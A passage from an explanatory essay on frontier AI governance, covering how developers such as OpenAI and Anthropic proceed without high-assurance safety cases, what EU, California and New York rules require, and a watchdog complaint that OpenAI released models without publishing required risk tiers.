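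OpenAI's first Astra model is a better example of that position. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards less than a month after warning that it could not rule out the model having critical hacking abilities. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4 in 2025. So far, developers that can no longer rely on one argument for safety have usually found another, or waited weeks or months, rather than stopping until they could make a high-assurance case.

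None of this tests Greenblatt's forecast, because he was writing about more powerful AI, which would be harder to secure and more expensive to hold back. A counterexample would be a company that stopped for a long time, without an accident or a failed test forcing it to, while its competitors continued. Mowshowitz, who expects Anthropic to keep going, has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

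Amodei wants AI development to slow down but still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". By that standard, the company continues until evidence of danger overturns that belief. A safety-case rule would require it to stop much earlier, as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was acceptable.

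### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules for frontier AI developers. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

The EU comes closest to asking for a safety case. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office a model report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. In it, they must justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins and supply the evidence from their risk assessment. They must also state the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. DeepMind's reviewers found no such statement in its safety case.

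Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with a weak safety argument could therefore face any of these measures, although withdrawing a model cannot undo harm already done or recover model files people have downloaded.

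California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report regularly to the state on the risks from models they use internally. They do not have to show that the risk is acceptable. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same kind of information as the reports California and the EU require.

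New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The adopted version instead follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it penalizes violations.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Must it argue that the risk is acceptable? | Who can refuse a release under it |
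|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Evidence and a justification, submitted to the AI Office | Yes, if it signs the code | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports | No | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |

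### When a company's own promises become law

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports on a complaint from September, in which the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. It said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, which would determine the safeguards. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

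OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. It had published assessments under the older framework, including the one that rated Astra's hacking abilities critical. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results could not make up for the missing one.

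OpenAI could have assigned the missing tiers privately, so their absence does not show that it failed to assess the risks. Whether it broke the law depends on what it had promised to do and to publish. Even if the complaint is right, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the income from a leading model. The complaint is a stronger argument for disclosure than for the penalty, because an outsider could spot the discrepancy just by comparing two public documents.

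The law also creates an incentive like the one Karnofsky described. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, explained that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. A promise to "consider relevant risks" is much harder to break than a promise to carry out four detailed assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. They may do this simply to keep things tidy, but it also lets a company set ambitious goals in one document and make narrower promises in the one a court might read. A legislature could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard for every framework.

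Amodei's outline for American legislation would go further than California's law. It includes required risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. People still disagree about who could stop a dangerous model. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill would make such a model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.
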